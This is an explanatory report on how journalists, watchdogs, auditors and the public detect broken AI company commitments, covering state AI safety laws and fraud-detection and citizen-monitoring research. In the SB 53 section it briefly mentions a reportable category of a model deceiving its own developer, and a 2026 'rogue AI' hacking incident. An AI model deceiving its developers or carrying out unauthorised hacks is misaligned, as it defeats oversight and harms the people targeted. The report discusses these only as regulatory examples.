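# Public scrutiny of AI company commitments: who detects broken promises, and what would make usage policies checkable

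## What have AI companies promised, and how could outsiders check it?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish rules for their customers, plans for handling dangerous models and descriptions of how their models should behave. Many of the statements in these documents are commitments, in which the company binds itself, firmly or loosely, to a practice. Public officials check a few of these commitments. Journalists, academics, watchdog groups and ordinary readers do much of the remaining checking. This is distributed public scrutiny, in which many outsiders examine an organisation without an official mandate or central direction.

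Most of the promises began as voluntary ones. The first published plan for severe risks dates from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such plans. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

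### Five kinds of document

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, sets out what customers may and may not do with a company's models. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* are an example. Customers are bound by the policy when they accept the terms of service, and the company enforces it by warning them or closing their accounts. The company's own obligations are less clear. A ban on weapons development binds the customer, even though it reads like a promise not to supply weapons developers. The company normally keeps the right to change the policy and to decide when to enforce it. An outsider who spots a breach can report it but cannot compel a response. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether companies enforce their own bans.

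A safety framework binds the company. It describes how the company will test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The version that METR excerpted in December 2025 commits OpenAI to not deploying a model with "High" capability in a risk area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to applying safeguards even during development once a model reaches "Critical". Some companies make much firmer commitments than others. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and mitigation fails, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Until 2026, no public authority had a specific power to enforce these commitments.

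Model behaviour policies, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, cover how the model itself should act, not what users may do with it. A company can only train a model towards the behaviour it describes, so a departure from the policy may reflect failed training rather than a broken promise. No outside body has a specific power to enforce these policies, but anyone with an account can question the model and compare its answers with the text.

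A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, issues them for new Claude models. A system card consists mostly of factual claims rather than promises, so it serves mainly as evidence of whether the company kept the promises in its safety framework.

The last kind of commitment is the customer contract, such as OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of Defense. A contract has more legal force than anything else on this list because it binds both parties and either can go to court. It can loosen a usage policy for one customer or add limits to it, but it is usually the hardest commitment to inspect because the public sees only the wording that the parties release or someone leaks.

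Under US consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can pursue a company for deceiving consumers in any of these documents. But the statement must be definite enough to be false, and "may utilize" probably is not.

### What companies must now publish

California went first with the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each such company must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the company's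 internal use of its models. The company decides what the framework says about each topic, so a weak framework can satisfy the law as long as it covers all ten and the company complies with it.

A company that breaks its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

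A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The Legislature did not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the company is the first to judge whether an edit counts. The company does not have to keep the old version online or mark what it changed, so a reader who wants to test the justification needs a saved copy of the earlier text.

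SB 53 does less for usage policies. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must include "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A system card containing the required information is enough. This gives outsiders a useful, dated statement of the rules for every major release. But the penalties do not apply to a company that states a restriction and then fails to enforce it, and the report need not include special terms for a single customer, since those are not "generally applicable". Federal customers are covered even less, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

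The public never sees much of what the law requires companies to disclose. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from public records requests, as are summaries of the risks from internal use. The public gets an annual report that anonymises and aggregates the incidents, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027.

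The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI fell outside the law, an outcome that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called a mistake.

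Earlier drafts of the bill would have made it easier for outsiders to check companies. One version required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted text requires none. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure to confidential filing, according to a California Legislature analysis.

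New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. Much of the wording of New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's. One difference that may matter to readers is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it could define "in detail" more exactly. The Act rules out private lawsuits over violations. Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first such state requirement. The auditor must report whether the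 company has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

| State law | Position in December 2026 | What the company must publish | Deadline for reporting incidents to the state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Framework, justified changes, transparency reports | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
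| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Framework, justified changes, transparency reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Framework, justified changes, transparency reports, redacted annual audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

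The European Union, by contrast, relies mainly on disclosure to regulators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These signatories send their safety framework and a report on each such model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies must also give the AI Office technical documentation on request, but that publishing it is only recommended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts Europe's disclosures to regulators with California's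 public reports. European regulators may therefore know far more than journalists, who will often learn more from what a company published for California.

Some basic questions about SB 53 were still open in November 2026, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is covered, because that depends on a count of computing operations that companies seldom publish. Congress might also override the state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a September draft that would do so while giving the federal government power to stop the release of unsafe models.

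The case for starting with disclosure is that officials do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which supplied much of the reasoning behind SB 53, also recommends that companies publish more, but pairs publication with whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, an approach it calls "trust but verify". California enacted the publishing duties more fully than the verification measures, which leaves much of the checking to whoever happens to read the documents.

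### Patrols, alarms and six steps

Political scientists have a standard vocabulary for this division of labour. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress seemed to put little effort into supervising government agencies because observers were looking for the wrong activity. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress samples an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. They argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols spend time on conduct that nobody objects to and, because they only sample, miss conduct that people would object to. With alarms, the complainants bear much of the burden of monitoring.

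The Illinois audit is a patrol, while SB 53 is mostly an alarm system. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The law also protects employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not if they go to a newspaper.

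Two assumptions in McCubbins and Schwartz's 1984 argument fit AI companies badly. The first is that citizens notice a violation because it hurts them, as a farmer notices a wrongly refused subsidy. When an AI company skips a safety test it promised to run, nobody outside the company feels any effect. The second is that someone can act on a complaint, as Congress can act against an agency. For many AI commitments, no authority has that job.

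It helps to break the process into steps. Suppose a company's safety framework promises that outside experts will test every major model before release, and the company then releases one without the test. For public scrutiny to correct this, six things have to happen:

1. The fact becomes available. The company discloses it, perhaps through a gap in a system card, or an insider leaks it.
2. Someone notices it among everything else that the company has published.
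3. That person understands it, and can tell a missing test from one that the company reported under another name.
4. They compare it with the promise, using the wording that was in force on the release date.
5. They publicise the gap widely enough, and credibly enough, to reach people who matter.
6. Someone with power responds. That could be an attorney general, a legislature, a large customer or the company's own board.

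A failure at any step defeats the rest. If $p_1$ is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, then the chance that scrutiny works is the product

$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5 \, p_6.$$

As a hypothetical example, if each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time. If five steps succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the chain succeeds about 6% of the time. Perfecting one of the five good steps then raises the total only to about 7%, while raising the bad one to 50% raises it to about 30%. Improving the weakest step therefore helps most, but which step is weakest depends on the commitment. It may be the comparison with an earlier version for a safety framework in California, while for a confidential contract it is more likely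 to be the first step.

Large numbers of outsiders help most with noticing problems. If 200 people read a document independently and each has a 1% chance of spotting a problem, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of them will. They can't help if the company has disclosed nothing, and they can't impose a penalty. An insider can change the order of events, because an employee who leaks a document has often already noticed the problem, understood it and compared it with the promise. One leak can then complete the first four steps at once, leaving only publicity and a response.

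## Who discovers corporate wrongdoing, and how much goes undiscovered?

Much of the evidence on who exposes corporate misconduct comes from financial fraud, because investors sue over it and the lawsuits leave a record. Fraud differs from a broken safety promise, notably in that its victims lose money, but much the same people are in a position to notice both: employees, journalists, officials and professionals who study companies.

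### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large US companies between 1996 and 2004, starting from 2,171 class actions in which shareholders claimed that a company had misled them. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so a serious fraud was unlikely to surface without one. Baseless suits were a bigger concern, so the economists dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They also kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets and applied a few narrower filters, which left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of these "frauds" may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

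To find out who exposed each case, the authors read about 800 news articles on it and looked for whoever had set events in motion. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, who became known as the whistleblower. They credited the media only when a story attributed its information to nobody else, not even an anonymous employee. A law student and at least one author coded every case independently, and the authors coded them all again a year later. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the date they chose for each case, which suggests that they had usually found when investors learned the news.

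It is still uncertain who exposed the fraud in some cases. Some that are credited to the press may have begun with an employee's secret tip to a journalist. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also have reasons to stay hidden. The study reassigned 17 cases to them because bets against the company had risen unusually far before the news broke. Those investors may have exposed the fraud, or they may only have heard about it early.

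In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Someone else exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share when larger frauds count for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
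| Media, including academic publications | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Customers and competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

These shares come from the 2009 manuscript of Dyck and colleagues' 2010 article. They replace those in an earlier working paper, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with 19%, industry regulators with 16%, the media and auditors with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%.

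Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to protect investors from false accounts, together exposed no more cases than employees did. Outsiders with no official mandate, including short sellers, analysts, the media, customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms, exposed 80 of the 152 cases, or just over half. Most of these outsiders were professionals with a financial or career interest in finding problems, so the study offers little evidence that ordinary readers catch much fraud by themselves.

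### What made detection more likely

The study also estimated what made a group more or less likely to be the one that exposed a fraud, treating all ten groups in the table as candidates in each case. A direct financial reward raised a group's chance by 23 percentage points, and a possible career benefit raised it by 11.5. Lacking inside information lowered it by 15.

These estimates mostly describe the pattern in the table rather than explain it. For example, only employees and auditors counted as having inside access, so the estimated effect of access includes anything else that sets those two groups apart. When the authors gave larger frauds more weight, they could no longer distinguish the effect of access from zero, and concluded that the difficulty of finding information stops mattering when the stakes are high. That conclusion seems too strong, because the underlying coefficient shrank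 by only about a quarter while its margin of error grew by more than half.

The evidence on financial rewards is stronger. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays a large share of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample but only 14% of the frauds in other industries. The gap remained after controlling for whether an industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were. Baseless suits were also less common in healthcare, so the rewards did not seem to attract false accusations. But the whole sample contains only 26 employee cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

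Without a reward, speaking up usually looks like a bad choice, and the people with the best access to information often have the most to lose. Dyck and colleagues found that, among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

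Journalists did better, at least on big stories. The study compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with peers in similar jobs at the same outlets. Within a year, three of the 17 (18%) had been promoted and none had been demoted, while 10% of the peers had been promoted and 12% demoted. The promotion figure is fragile because it rests on so few people, and after three years the two groups' promotion rates were almost equal. The difference in demotions lasted longer.

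Journalists gain more from exposing a famous company, and the cases the media uncovered were unusually large. Their median cost in fines and settlements was about $146 million, compared with $34 million for all 152 cases. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* broke ten of the eleven stories from daily news outlets. The paper warns against relying on the press to monitor smaller companies or "smaller and more technical violations". A safety test that a company quietly left out of a system card could easily be a violation of that kind.

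### Tips inside organisations

Employees also exposed the most cases in more recent figures on a different sort of fraud, in which people defraud their own employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about such cases every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common source, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. Customers, vendors, competitors and other outsiders supplied 34%, which implies that an outsider's tip exposed roughly one case in seven.

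Those outsiders mostly did business with the organisation and could see something go wrong, such as an odd invoice. A member of the public who reads a published policy can't see such problems. Organisations with a formal reporting channel also caught fraud sooner, after a median of 11 months rather than 17. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because an organisation that sets up a hotline has probably invested in other controls as well.

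ACFE's members choose which of their own investigations to submit, and a case qualifies only if the investigation is complete and the investigator is reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The sample therefore leaves out frauds that nobody discovered or solved. It also covers theft from organisations rather than deception by them, and an employee may be much more willing to report a colleague's theft to a manager than to expose their employer's deception publicly. Even after these frauds were discovered, the media learned of only 1% of them.

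### Why known cases can't show what was missed

The media's 13% is a share of the frauds that somebody found, so it doesn't measure how well journalists detect fraud. Suppose that the media exposed 20 frauds and others exposed 132. The media's share of known cases would be 13% however many frauds went undiscovered, but journalists would have caught one in eight frauds if there were 160 in total and one in eighty if there were 1,600.

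Shares can also mislead about changes over time. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditing and protected employees who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the auditors' share of cases rose from 6% before the Act to 24% after it, while the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. They read the fall as a sign that job protection had not encouraged employees to come forward. But much of the fall follows from the rise in the auditors' share, which cut everyone else's combined share from 94% to 76%. That alone would lower the employees' share from 18% to about 15%, even if they exposed as many frauds as before. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the protection failed, although the figures give no sign that it worked. This matters for laws such as California's SB 53, which also protects employees who report.

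Outsiders need to know the detection rate, the share of all wrongdoing that anyone ever discovers. Estimating it requires a group of companies where nearly all wrongdoing was discovered.

### The Arthur Andersen estimate

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) examines a group of companies that came under unusually close scrutiny, the former clients of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, and all of them needed a new auditor when it collapsed after the Enron scandal. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for hidden problems, as did journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors. The paper counts frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way when the scrutiny began, so the scrutiny could expose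 them but could not have deterred them.

The method compares these companies with ordinary ones. In each group, let $f$ be the share of companies that committed fraud and $c$ the chance that a fraud comes to light. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then $d = f \times c$. Dividing the figure for ordinary companies by the figure for Andersen's former clients gives

$$\frac{d_{\text{ordinary}}}{d_{\text{Andersen}}} = \frac{f_{\text{ordinary}}}{f_{\text{Andersen}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{ordinary}}}{c_{\text{Andersen}}}.$$

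If both groups committed fraud equally often, the $f$ terms cancel. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, $c_{\text{Andersen}}$ equals 1 and the right-hand side reduces to $c_{\text{ordinary}}$, the share of frauds normally detected. The estimate of that share is therefore the normal rate of discovery divided by the rate under heavy scrutiny.

Accounting restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, illustrate the calculation. The study excludes corrections of clerical errors. Its published totals imply that restatements were exposed at about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 0.34, so by this measure about a third of the misreporting came to light in normal times.

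The estimated detection rate of 0.34 depends on both assumptions. If the heavy scrutiny exposed only 80% of the misreporting at Andersen's former clients, the true rate would be 0.34 × 0.8, or about 0.27. This error would make the estimate too high, which is why the authors call it an upper bound. But if Andersen's clients had been 50% more prone to misreporting than other companies, the true rate would be 0.34 × 1.5, or about 0.51, and the estimate would be too low.

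The paper therefore focuses on showing that Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest. They were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of actual or suspected misreporting from 1998 to 2000. A repeat of the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, also found no significant difference.

A harder problem is that a new auditor has a strong incentive to correct a discredited predecessor's books, including judgement calls that nobody would have considered fraudulent. That would raise the count for Andersen's former clients and make normal detection look worse than it was. Frauds that auditors exposed are less open to this objection and give a similar rate of 0.29, but the published figures imply that this rate is based on only about 7 cases among Andersen's former clients and 14 elsewhere. The other two measures give higher rates,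 0.47 for securities class actions and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases. The paper's preferred estimate combines the two measures that auditors could most directly affect, because the extra scrutiny is more likely to have exposed nearly all of those cases. That estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of roughly 10% for all such fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%. Smaller companies may be even less likely to be caught. The detection rate for class-action fraud was 0.29 among companies with less than $750 million in assets, compared with 0.47 among large ones.

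None of these rates applies directly to AI commitments. Large listed companies publish audited accounts in a standard format, and lawyers and investors can make money by finding mistakes in them, yet most fraud still seems to have escaped notice. Few of those aids exist for someone checking a safety framework, so it would be optimistic to assume that outsiders catch most broken commitments. The Andersen episode doesn't show how much outsiders could find by trying harder, because although some of the extra scrutiny came from journalists and short sellers, the new auditors had access to companies' internal records.

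### What happens when a local newspaper closes

Outside attention might also change how companies behave. The fraud studies above don't test that, but newspaper closures offer a way to. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, has described papers closing for reasons such as the loss of classified advertising to the internet. These reasons have little to do with how a nearby factory treats its workers or its waste, so if misconduct at local facilities rises after a closure, the loss of coverage is a plausible cause.

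*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that violations at facilities of listed US companies rose by 1.1%, and penalties by 15.2%, after the local newspaper closed. The increases appeared within three years, according to the Rotterdam School of Management. The paper reported that local economic conditions, the local level of fraud and the condition of the companies did not drive the result. These checks address the possibility that a town's economic decline both closed its newspaper and led employers to cut corners.

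Without a local paper, a facility that would have had 100 violations had about 101, while $1 million in penalties became about $1.15 million. Violations seem to have become more serious rather than much more frequent, and Talking Biz News reported that Heese found many violations to be more severe in towns without a paper. Heese's explanation is that a company can pay a regulator's penalty without harm to its reputation if the local media ignores it.

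On that account, a regulator had already found the violation, and the newspaper made it embarrassing. This is publicity, the fifth of the six steps that public scrutiny has to complete. The study's data come from violations that led to penalties. If local reporting sometimes alerts regulators to problems, some violations would have gone unrecorded after a newspaper closed, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one.

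*When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* studies how the decline of local newspapers affects companies' social responsibility work. The journalists featured in it thought that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies could partly replace local papers as monitors. Frontier AI companies already get national coverage, so they don't usually lack press attention. But some long technical documents may still escape scrutiny because no reporter has time to read them.

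### When outsiders did well

Outsiders did best when checking companies was already part of their work. Analysts read accounts for a living, industry regulators can demand documents, and customers see their own invoices. Dyck and colleagues explained these groups' advantage over shareholders and lawyers by the information people pick up as a by-product of their jobs. An AI company's business customers may be in a similar position if they test models before buying them. A reader of the company's website has to seek out such information, usually without pay.

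People were also more likely to expose fraud when they gained from doing so. A journalist who catches a famous AI company breaking a promise can expect a career benefit, but the benefit is probably smaller for a lesser-known developer or a dull clause. The case for paying insiders is stronger, and Dyck and colleagues proposed extending rewards like those in the False Claims Act to corporate fraud in general. The Act currently pays only when the government is the victim, so an employee who reveals that a company skipped a promised safety test would normally get nothing from it. That makes leaks from AI companies harder to rely on as a routine check.

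Judging by the newspaper study, publicity can discipline a company that cares about its reputation, even when an official detected the wrongdoing. Regulators who keep incident reports confidential, as California will for individual AI incidents, give up most of that effect. The best experiments on whether people without professional training or pay can apply the same pressure were done in villages and public services rather than companies.

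## When does monitoring by ordinary citizens work?

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) offers an unusually direct comparison between official inspectors and ordinary citizens. It reports a randomised experiment in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia, each of which was about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the labour, and could steal by billing for gravel that never arrived or workers it never paid.

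### Audits and meetings in 608 villages

In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect the project and read out its findings at an open village meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

Olken also tried to strengthen the meetings at which each road team had to account for its spending. Usually 30 to 50 people came, most of them local leaders, because the village head decided whom to invite and Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited. In 199 villages, Olken sent out 300 or 500 extra invitations before each meeting. In another 202, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the research staff read a summary of the replies aloud. Olken assigned the audits and the invitations independently, so some villages had both.

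To measure theft, engineers dug ten core samples from each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked workers about their pay and suppliers about their prices. Missing spending was the difference between what the village reported spending and the road's estimated cost. Builders always lose some material, so Olken built four short test roads to measure normal losses. On average, about 24% of spending was missing.

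The threat of an audit cut missing spending on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points, and one alternative calculation gave a fall of 4.8. The evidence was firmer when Olken counted the roads together with culverts and other works built alongside them, which gave a fall of 9.1 points.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and corruption came up more often at the larger meetings. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, which Olken could not distinguish from zero. Participation may still have reduced missing spending, because his figures for the invitations are compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 5-point rise. That range includes an effect as large as that of the audits.

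The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages they visited but rarely found direct evidence of corruption. Most faults were missing paperwork or skipped procedures, which would not have supported a prosecution. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the inspection itself, since missing spending fell about as much in villages where the auditors came only after the road was finished as in those they also visited during the work. It fell furthest, to about 6%, where the village head faced re-election within two years. The audits therefore seem to have worked partly because voters learned what an inspector with access to the accounts had found.

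Officials also adapted to the audits. The auditors did not check who had been hired, and in audited villages relatives of the project head became about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken suspected that jobs for relatives had replaced some of the theft, though project heads may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work harder.

### Free-riding, and where participation helped

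The invitations did reduce the theft of wages, cutting missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the calculation. They had no measurable effect on missing materials. Because materials made up more than two-thirds of spending on the roads and unskilled labour only about a fifth, total missing spending barely changed.

In Olken's survey, villagers' suspicions of corruption tracked overpriced materials but had almost no relation to missing wages, which suggests that they didn't know more about wages than about materials such as gravel. But they had more to gain from exposing wage theft. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work as volunteers and then billing the project for their wages, so a labourer who exposed this could claim the money.

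Someone who exposed missing gravel had to share the benefit with the whole village. Olken estimated that each dollar of stolen materials costs a village $3.41 in lost use of the road, so recovering $100 worth of gravel would be worth $341 to the village, or about 14 cents to each of its roughly 2,500 adults. Few people would confront the village head for that amount. Economists call it free-riding when people leave such work to others and still enjoy the result.

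The comment forms reduced missing spending on the roads only when schools handed them out. The reduction was 5 to 9 points, though not every estimate was statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, the comments were more favourable to the project, which suggests that the heads had chosen friendly recipients.

Meetings in villages with forms were no more likely to discuss corruption than those in villages with invitations alone, but they were more likely to act on it, such as by demanding the money back or asking for an audit. Olken's explanation is that people who already suspected a problem learned from the forms that their neighbours agreed. Such responses still occurred at only about 3% of all meetings.

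### Two experiments in Ugandan clinics

Patients gain directly from a better clinic, so citizen monitoring ought to work better for health care than for roads. Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested such monitoring at 50 rural dispensaries in Uganda. Local organisations held village meetings where they told residents how their clinic was performing and helped them plan how to hold its staff to account. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinics more and the staff appeared to be working harder. Child deaths fell, and infants weighed more. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2019), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, re-analysed the data and confirmed the changes in staff behaviour and clinic use, but qualified some of the other results.

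In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested a programme closely modelled on the first one. Their main comparison covered 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Each community in the programme received a report card comparing its clinic with the district average. About 100 residents met to draw up an action plan, and some of them then negotiated a "social contract" with the clinic's staff. The organisers returned every six months to check progress.

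After 20 months, the researchers found no significant effect on citizen monitoring, use of the clinics, child mortality or other health outcomes. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but very small benefits. The 95% confidence intervals excluded improvements larger than 0.07 standard deviations in use of the clinics, 0.05 in health outcomes and 0.03 in child mortality. Researchers conventionally regard an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as weak.

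The quality of treatment did improve, by 0.07 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.12), and clinics ran out of important drugs less often. Since residents were not applying more pressure, the staff were probably responding to the report cards and meetings themselves. The improvement in treatment was nearly twice as large where local government officials had attended the meetings. This may be because officials, unlike patients, could discipline health workers, but officials also chose whether to attend and may have picked clinics that were already more willing to change.

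Raffler and colleagues suggest that the first programme achieved more because health was much worse when it began. Across Uganda, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2004, compared with 59 in 2014, when the second programme started. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where the figure was 145, also reduced child deaths, while programmes in Tanzania (59) and Indonesia (28) had no detectable effect on health. Within the second Ugandan experiment, child mortality fell significantly in the areas where it had been highest. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few countries and one subgroup. The first experiment was also much smaller, so chance may have inflated its results.

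Better health doesn't show that citizen monitoring worked. In Sierra Leone, more people used the clinics, but the researchers found no increase in citizen pressure. Of the six experiments that Raffler and colleagues compared, five measured this pressure, and only the first Ugandan experiment found an increase.

Several things may explain why residents did not press harder. Fewer than 20% of households in the programme's villages had heard of the meetings, although 100 active residents might have been enough. Patients also couldn't easily tell who was to blame for a failure. An empty drug cabinet could mean that staff had stolen the medicine or that the government had never delivered it, and a report card comparing clinics could not show which. Even residents who were sure the staff were at fault had little power to punish them.

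### Why public complaints worked better in China

Polluting firms in China answer to a regulator that can punish them. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a nationwide experiment in which recruited volunteers complained about firms that violated pollution standards. Firms were randomly assigned to public or private complaints. The public complaints were posts addressed to the regulator on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In the paper's 2022 draft, public complaints cut violations by more than 60%. The published version also reported that they substantially reduced violations and emissions, and that private complaints led to more modest improvements.

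Public complaints worked better than private ones, which suggests that regulators lacked more than information. A public post told them about a violation and also showed them that other people could see it and would see whether they acted. SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* reports that posts with more likes and shares made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site. The researchers concluded that public complaints seemed to make regulators worry less about economic growth and more about public unrest over pollution.

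To check whether regulators responded to the complaints by neglecting other polluters, the researchers targeted a larger share of firms with complaints in some prefectures than in others. Pollution from the remaining firms did not rise to offset the gains.

The volunteers complained when a firm broke a pollution standard, so the regulator did not have to decide whether the firm's conduct was objectionable. Relying on a standard also lowered the risk of accusing an innocent firm, a common problem when crowds investigate online. The government had invited complaints, and the 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* stresses that the volunteers used officially approved channels.

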